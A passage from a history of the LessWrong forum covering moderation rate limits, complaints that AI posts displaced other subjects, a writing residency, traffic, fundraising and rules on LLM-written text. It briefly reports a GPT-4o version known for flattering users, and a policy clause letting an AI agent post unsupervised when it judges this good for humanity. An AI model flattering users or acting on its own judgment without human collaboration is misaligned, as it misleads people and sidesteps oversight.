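Others worried that the limits would suppress dissent. Raemon replied that LessWrong's readers like good criticism of their own views. For a long time the site's most upvoted post was a critique of the Singularity Institute by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Raemon thought that people who complained about downvotes had usually argued badly or repeated old points, but acknowledged that weak comments tend to gain karma when they agree with the consensus and lose it when they don't. The limits are therefore unlikely to affect excellent critics, but mediocre critics are more likely to be limited than equally mediocre supporters. This matters especially for newcomers,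 since few people's first criticisms are excellent.

One moderator thought the automatic limits affected very few people. A user disagreed, in a reply they had to wait seven days to write. A team member was then surprised at how quickly the limits took effect, said it was "quite bad" that a single exchange could trigger such a harsh one, and promised to discuss changing the numbers. The rules also changed how at least one person voted. This person compared the thresholds to an invitation to bring three friends on a drive-by shooting, and had become reluctant to strongly downvote anything but the worst comments.

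### The dispute of April 2024

In April 2024 the user who had protested about a manual limit a year earlier wrote a long complaint about a new wave of limits. It listed more than a dozen restricted users, including some who had contributed for years and several whose comments averaged more than two karma. Many seemed to have received the same three-week limit with no explanation. The user had expected to find that the team was punishing people who doubted the danger from AI, but found plenty of limited users who shared the team's fears, though one person's list can't rule out bias.

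The limits came from an experiment with a new rule. Kave, a moderator, explained that it flagged people whose negative-scoring comments had received several downvotes from users with over 1,000 karma. Kave and habryka reviewed each case in this wave, and the team rate-limited about 60% of the people flagged. Kave did not think the rule had "an amazing track record so far", and accepted that the team should perhaps have built a way to explain the limits to the people affected.

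Habryka, who leads the site, felt good about limiting everyone on the list. Unlike banned users, people under a limit could still complain and take part in discussions of their own posts, as this thread showed. When someone objected that nearly all of them were sincerely trying, habryka answered that what mattered was a person's effect on the discussion, not their effort, and that comments that did no active harm could still bury better ones. Habryka had spent many hundreds of hours giving detailed feedback and found that it rarely helped after the first attempt. Habryka also claimed to set a higher bar for limiting people who disagreed with the team, and to judge them by how they reasoned, such as whether they were willing to speak in probabilities, rather than by what they concluded.

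The complainant objected that the team had punished people without first telling them which rule they had broken. Habryka replied that LessWrong had no laws, only something like case law, because people push up against any clear line. *Pick two*, a later response to the complaint by someone with experience of writing rules, supports part of this defence. It argues that rules should ideally be concise, comprehensive and clear, but their writers can usually manage only two of the three.

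Habryka quoted messages in which the team had given the complainant feedback in April 2023, including a specific criticism from Ruby about failing to argue in terms of probabilities. But one of the messages read "the rate limit is your warning", which confirms that no warning came before the limit. Habryka thought that established users, unlike most new ones, deserve an explanation and a chance to argue, and admitted that the team had not given established users enough chance to push back this time.

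Someone in the thread asked whether the limits had improved anything the team cared about. A team member answered that the automatic ones had probably had a relatively minor effect, because the team had set them leniently, and that their effect was hard to separate from everything else that was happening. According to another answer, the automatic limits helped the moderators by dealing quickly with most doubtful users. Previously, the moderators would let a list of these users grow, feel that banning them was too harsh, and eventually approve them all. A better test would be whether good writers enjoyed the site more or readers thought the comments had improved, but the team had not tried to measure either.

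## Late 2023 to 2026: complaints about lost rationality content, and a second influx

In December 2023, eleven months after the team began boosting rationality posts, a staff member called jacobjacob opened a thread asking users how they felt about LessWrong. At least a dozen replies brought up AI posts. Many people also had complaints that were not specific to AI, such as groupthink or the tone of the comments.

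### What users said in December 2023

Tag filters had solved the problem for some readers. One who had hidden all AI posts sometimes forgot that other people came to LessWrong for AI. Filters helped less for a software developer who had followed Yudkowsky's early essays on AI easily but couldn't tell whether the newer technical posts were a new science or nonsense. The developer no longer felt able to recommend the site as a source of rational thinking, and wondered whether some voters were upvoting posts they didn't understand because the subject seemed important. Another user thought weak AI posts got high karma far too easily. If so, AI's larger share among high-karma posts, which Raemon noticed in 2022, partly reflected voters' interests as well as good writing.

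Raemon had also feared that the site would gradually put off people who wrote about other subjects, and the thread contains one fairly clear case. The writer lsusr had been losing enthusiasm for a year and a half, and named the rise of alignment posts as the most obvious change. Hiding them didn't help much, because lsusr thought a tolerance for unfalsifiable claims had spread to the rest of the site. lsusr used to post strange ideas immediately but now held them back, expecting a discouraging reception. lsusr also thought YouTube had a much larger audience than essays, so AI was only one of several reasons.

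The complaints about groupthink and tone were more varied. One user slightly dreaded logging on, though they thought the groupthink had eased in the past year or two. Another believed senior users had stopped trying to work things out and now wrote manifestos. A third blamed newcomers who didn't understand how LessWrong users were supposed to reason. This was partly a complaint about AI, which had brought many of those newcomers to the site. The complaints about format were milder. People disliked long posts without summaries, rambling comments, and a new feature for publishing written conversations between users.

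One user complained about both AI and groupthink. The user doubted that AI would inevitably kill everyone, and felt that people on LessWrong had once treated doubters as potential allies but now considered them not worth talking to. The user conceded that this might be the right priority, and compared the complaint to objecting when factories switch from luxuries to essential supplies during a crisis.

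Others saw no decline. A writer on fertility and embryo screening, who took little part in the alignment discussion, found the comments on their posts unusually good. A reader who had discovered the site nearly two years earlier warned that new readers can mistakenly see a decline because they quickly read the best posts of many years and then have to wait for new ones. That could explain much of the nostalgia, but not why a writer like lsusr had become reluctant to post.

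### The argument of June 2025

In June 2025, the user sunwillrise repeated the complaint in *sunwillrise's Shortform* (2024), a page of short notes, observing that many well-known writers had gone quiet. Wei Dai hadn't written a post in over a year, and Yudkowsky and the blogger Scott Alexander commented only about every three months. sunwillrise missed the breadth of the early site, where people discussed economics, medicine and science for the sake of learning about them. The site was now "mostly just AI", sunwillrise wrote, and even on other subjects the comments no longer grew into long, productive discussions.

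The list is good evidence that writers left, but not that AI posts drove them out. Several people on it, including TurnTrout, Quintin Pope and Richard Ngo, worked on AI alignment themselves. The list also mistakenly cited a farewell post by lsusr that was an April Fools' joke. The claim that discussions had become thinner is based on memory.

Gwern, a long-standing member known for research essays, was on the list and gave reasons for leaving. Gwern had a personal website with features that LessWrong couldn't match, had more to write than time to write it, and got less out of arguing than before. No change to LessWrong would have reversed this. But Gwern also thought the site had narrowed "under the pressure of ever-shorter AI timelines", meaning estimates of how soon very powerful AI will arrive. The old LessWrong had been closer to a general technology site, and its readers would probably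 have loved Gwern's eleven or so pages on cat psychology, but there now seemed little point in submitting them. Gwern had also kept some AI material off LessWrong, setting up a Reddit forum in 2020 for papers on scaling up AI systems to avoid flooding the site with them.

Ruby disagreed that the site's scope had narrowed, saying that the team had taken many steps to preserve it but that a lot of people had arrived because of AI or had become interested in it since. The two accounts are compatible, because Ruby was describing what the site allowed and encouraged, while Gwern was describing what an author could expect people to read, which matters more to a writer deciding where to publish an essay on cats. Ruby hoped that people did not think of LessWrong as merely an AI website, but another user answered that many people in technology circles did.

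Ben Pace pointed out that most people don't keep blogging for ten years anywhere, so a list of those who stopped needs no special explanation. This is the best reply to the list, and sunwillrise accepted it. But it doesn't explain why new writers hadn't replaced them, which Gwern considered the better question. Gwern saw a shortage of good new writers across the internet and suspected that social media and chat services had cut off the path people used to take from comments to essays. If so, LessWrong mostly didn't cause its own problem.

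sunwillrise thought the site would have to train its own writers once it had attracted the obvious candidates, and saw little sign that anyone had made this a priority. Garrett Baker answered that LessWrong no longer really aimed to refine the art of rationality, and that this was the right choice. People who have learned the basics, Baker argued, get better at reasoning by solving problems in some field and reporting back, just as martial artists improve by fighting. Baker pointed to recent posts on genetic enhancement, British naval power and cancer treatments as well as AI. This resembles Raemon's view in 2022 that the most useful rationality posts came from people who had done something difficult. It does concede much of sunwillrise's description, though, and Ruby had called the art of rationality the site's core mission.

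Joseph Miller, an alignment researcher, suggested moving all AI posts to the Alignment Forum. Miller wasn't sure that discussion had declined, but thought that if it had, the cause might be that LessWrong had become "a de facto academic journal for AI safety research", where many people would publish without any interest in rationality. The team had rejected such a move in 2022. Miller's own case shows why the move would be hard to carry out. After more than two years in the field, Miller didn't know how to get permission to post on the Alignment Forum, and expected the relevant people to see anything published on LessWrong anyway.

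Habryka flatly denied that the old site was better, and told people to read a randomly chosen comment section from ten years earlier. Nobody in the thread reported any results. Said Achmiz, a prolific critic, came closest to a test by reviewing the last 20 curated posts, which moderators pick out as especially good. Achmiz thought only three deserved curation, six were acceptable but not good enough to curate, and five should not have been promoted at all. The other six were technical AI posts, which Achmiz mostly declined to judge. Habryka thought the same list showed a solid success rate. There is no comparable list from the old site, so Achmiz's review can't show whether quality fell.

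### Critics as a reason to leave

About two months later, habryka banned Achmiz for three years. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), habryka argued that Achmiz's comments discouraged authors. A typical exchange began with a short question implying that the author had been careless. The author wrote a long answer, Achmiz dismissed it, and after several rounds the author gave up and probably didn't post again. Habryka estimated that answering a critical comment takes about five times as long as writing one, so a comment written in ten minutes can take an author most of an hour to answer. Authors also felt they had to respond, because Achmiz maintained that anyone who didn't answer a simple request for clarification should be seen as ignorant.

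The evidence comes from what users told habryka over the years, including many who found posting unrewarding, rather than from a count of people who left. Gwern had said in June that Achmiz was not the reason for posting less. Another user in that discussion thought getting no response would be far more discouraging than criticism. Some people also valued what Achmiz did. *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026) argues that the ban contradicts the site's own values, and that an author who can't explain an idea to Achmiz probably doesn't understand it. Habryka partly agreed, crediting Achmiz with helping to keep LessWrong from becoming a place where people only praise one another.

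Achmiz's questions could discourage people from writing on any subject. If habryka was right about their effect, LessWrong would have lost some writers even without the rise in AI posts.

### An attempt to find new writers

The Inkhaven programme gave the team a chance to test Gwern's question about the next generation. In November 2025, 41 writers paid to spend the month at Lighthaven, the team's campus in Berkeley, and publish something every day. Lightcone Infrastructure reported in a December fundraising post that Inkhaven writers produced about 212 of November's 748 LessWrong posts. Their posts averaged 50 karma, against 27.8 for the rest, and made up 11 of the month's top 20, so an Inkhaven post was about three times as likely as any other to reach the top 20.

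The comparison somewhat favours the programme. Forty-one people writing daily for a month would produce about 1,200 pieces, so perhaps only a sixth of the pieces appeared on LessWrong, and the writers may have chosen their best. Still, one user quoted in the fundraising post found the range of topics much broader than in September, when the frontpage had felt "corporate" and the interesting discussion had moved from posts to short notes. In 2022 the team had thought commissioning rationality posts would be fairly expensive, but Inkhaven nearly covered its costs because the writers paid to attend.

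### AI's share of posts after 2022

The team doesn't appear to have published an update of Raemon's 2022 chart, either by tag or by karma. Achmiz sorted 20 curated posts and classed 30% of them as technical AI posts. But the sample is small, moderators had selected the posts, and some of the others may also have been about AI.

Another discussion, apparently from 2023 or later, about how much LessWrong covered AI policy allows a rough estimate of AI's share of the whole site. One participant guessed that about 15% of all submissions were about AI governance and outreach, and judged that 34% of a sample of posts with the AI tag were about governance. Together, these figures imply that about 44% of all submissions were about AI (15% divided by 34%). The participant later widened the 15% guess to 10–20%, which would put AI's share between 29% and 59%. Another user looked at the same titles and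 counted less than half as many governance posts. These numbers fit the impression that AI is the largest subject on the site, but they can't show whether its share has risen or fallen since 2022.

### Chatbots send new users

The newcomers of 2023 had mostly come from search engines and news stories. By 2025 people were also arriving through chatbots. Raemon reported in mid-2025 that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts saying they had discovered an emergent, self-aware being while talking to an LLM. The posts usually looked LLM-written. The recent average was about eight a day, up from less than one, according to a colleague's figures.

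One reader checked whether chatbots were behind this by asking several of them where to publish such material, and all of them included LessWrong in their suggestions. The check took only 20 minutes. The reader had previously mentioned LessWrong on some of the accounts, which could have influenced the answers, but others were free accounts with no history. The fundraising post estimates that language models send hundreds to thousands of people to the site every day. Its chart shows a sharp rise in rejected posts in March 2025, which habryka attributes to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o known for flattering its users.

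By early 2026 the submissions had become harder to judge. Fewer people claimed to have awakened a chatbot, and more described months of experiments on the inner workings of a model, in plausible technical language but without explaining why the results should matter. The moderators disagreed about some of these submissions. One commenter argued that a higher minimum standard might not be enough. LessWrong had accepted mediocre work from students because feedback helped them improve, but chatbot text of the same quality takes up the same space on the site, and feedback on it may teach nobody anything.

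### Rules for text written by LLMs

The team wrote its first full policy on AI writing in response to the growing number of such submissions. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025), published that March, allowed people to use AI as an assistant if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. It suggested spending at least one minute per 50 words. Writers also had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant, but they could include unedited AI text in a labelled, collapsed section. The team later barred first-time writers from using any AI text.

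The policy generally required AI agents to have a human collaborator, but an agent could post alone if it had information that was not widely known and believed that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future.

In practice the rule about style amounted to a ban on LLM writing. The moderators enforced it fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones, as they admitted in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026). Under the revised policy, text that an LLM wrote or substantially edited must appear in a visibly labelled block, even if a person revised it afterwards. Authors don't have to label light editing by an LLM, or their own prose about facts or arguments they found with an LLM's help. The site now automatically rejects posts that score too high on an LLM detector, including those by established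 users.

The main reason for the change was that readers take an author's words as evidence of what the author believes. When an author writes that a claim is certain, readers can ask why, but if an LLM chose the words, the author may reread the sentence and find that they aren't so confident. Even an LLM asked only to edit can change the meaning by adding qualifications or swapping words. One moderator partly disagreed, and was more concerned that publishing a sentence implies that someone thought it worth saying. This moderator wanted the blocks of LLM text to look like quotations, so that a reader skimming a post wouldn't mistake them for the author's own words.

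Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, objected that the rules seemed to cover several of his popular posts. He often dictated a draft, had an LLM tidy it up in his style and edited the result. Habryka answered that tidying up dictation was fine if the editing was light. Nanda then proposed letting authors declare that they stood behind a piece as if they had written every word. Habryka didn't trust people to judge this correctly, because he had seen even high-karma users get it wrong. Another user's experience supports his caution. They had dictated two thirds of a long series and saw no problem with the LLM's versions, but later found them basically useless and rewrote nearly every sentence by hand.

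Under these rules, writers on every subject should know what they believe and why. In that respect, the rules protect the site's original standards better than a ten-point bonus for rationality posts could, though they can't make anyone write about a subject other than AI.

### More traffic, and how the team described its purpose

In its December 2025 post, Lightcone Infrastructure called the year LessWrong's biggest yet. Nearly twice as many people visited as in previous years, while sessions and page views rose by about 65%. The average visitor therefore came less often, perhaps because chatbots and news stories sent many people who looked once and left. The amount of new content more than tripled, but much of it broke the policy on AI writing, so moderators had much more work and the number of good posts did not necessarily rise.

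The team responded to the volume with new moderation software, which cut processing time by around 40%, and a new frontpage feed. The feed picks old and recent posts and comments that each reader seems likely to want. The team meant it to improve on the list of recent discussion, where habryka could no longer find the interesting parts even by reading for two hours a day. Habryka wasn't satisfied with the feed either, and thought it showed too many old posts and too little current discussion, though readers who miss the older essays may mind this less.

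The fundraising post says that much of the organisation's work in 2025 "should be viewed through the lens" of helping humanity respond to transformative AI, or AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. In January 2023, Ruby had described AI as one important problem that did not define LessWrong. Ruby's statement was about LessWrong, whereas the post also covers Lighthaven and websites such as *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, and was addressed to donors, many of whom care mainly about AI. Even so, the post's section on LessWrong introduces the site as a place for seeking truth and then as one of the biggest influences on how the world relates to AI. Habryka wrote that none of the growth in traffic mattered unless it reached people with influence over the future and improved their decisions.

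In the previous year's fundraiser post, which the 2025 post quotes at length, Habryka asked whether LessWrong made its readers saner. He found this hard to answer, and pointed out that the site had paid early attention to the COVID pandemic, cryptocurrency and psychology's replication crisis as well as AI. The 2025 post updates that answer mainly by citing the growing importance of AI. Choosing an important subject early is some evidence of good judgement, but it doesn't show that reading LessWrong in 2025 made people reason better.

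Funders had long measured the site in a similar way. Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people in 2020 and about 350 in 2023 who it thought were doing promising work on catastrophic risks such as AI, and asked what had helped them. Its 2020 estimate put LessWrong's cost at $46 per unit of impact, lower than that of every other organisation listed except SPARC, a mostly volunteer-run programme. The surveys did not count readers who had only learned to make better decisions about medicine or money. Open Philanthropy later stopped funding Lightcone, leaving it dependent mostly on individual donors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

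Lightcone Infrastructure needed about $2 million for 2026, and habryka expected to shut it down if it raised less than $1.4 million, though LessWrong's content would have been preserved somewhere. The donation page for Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155, which may not include gifts made in other ways.
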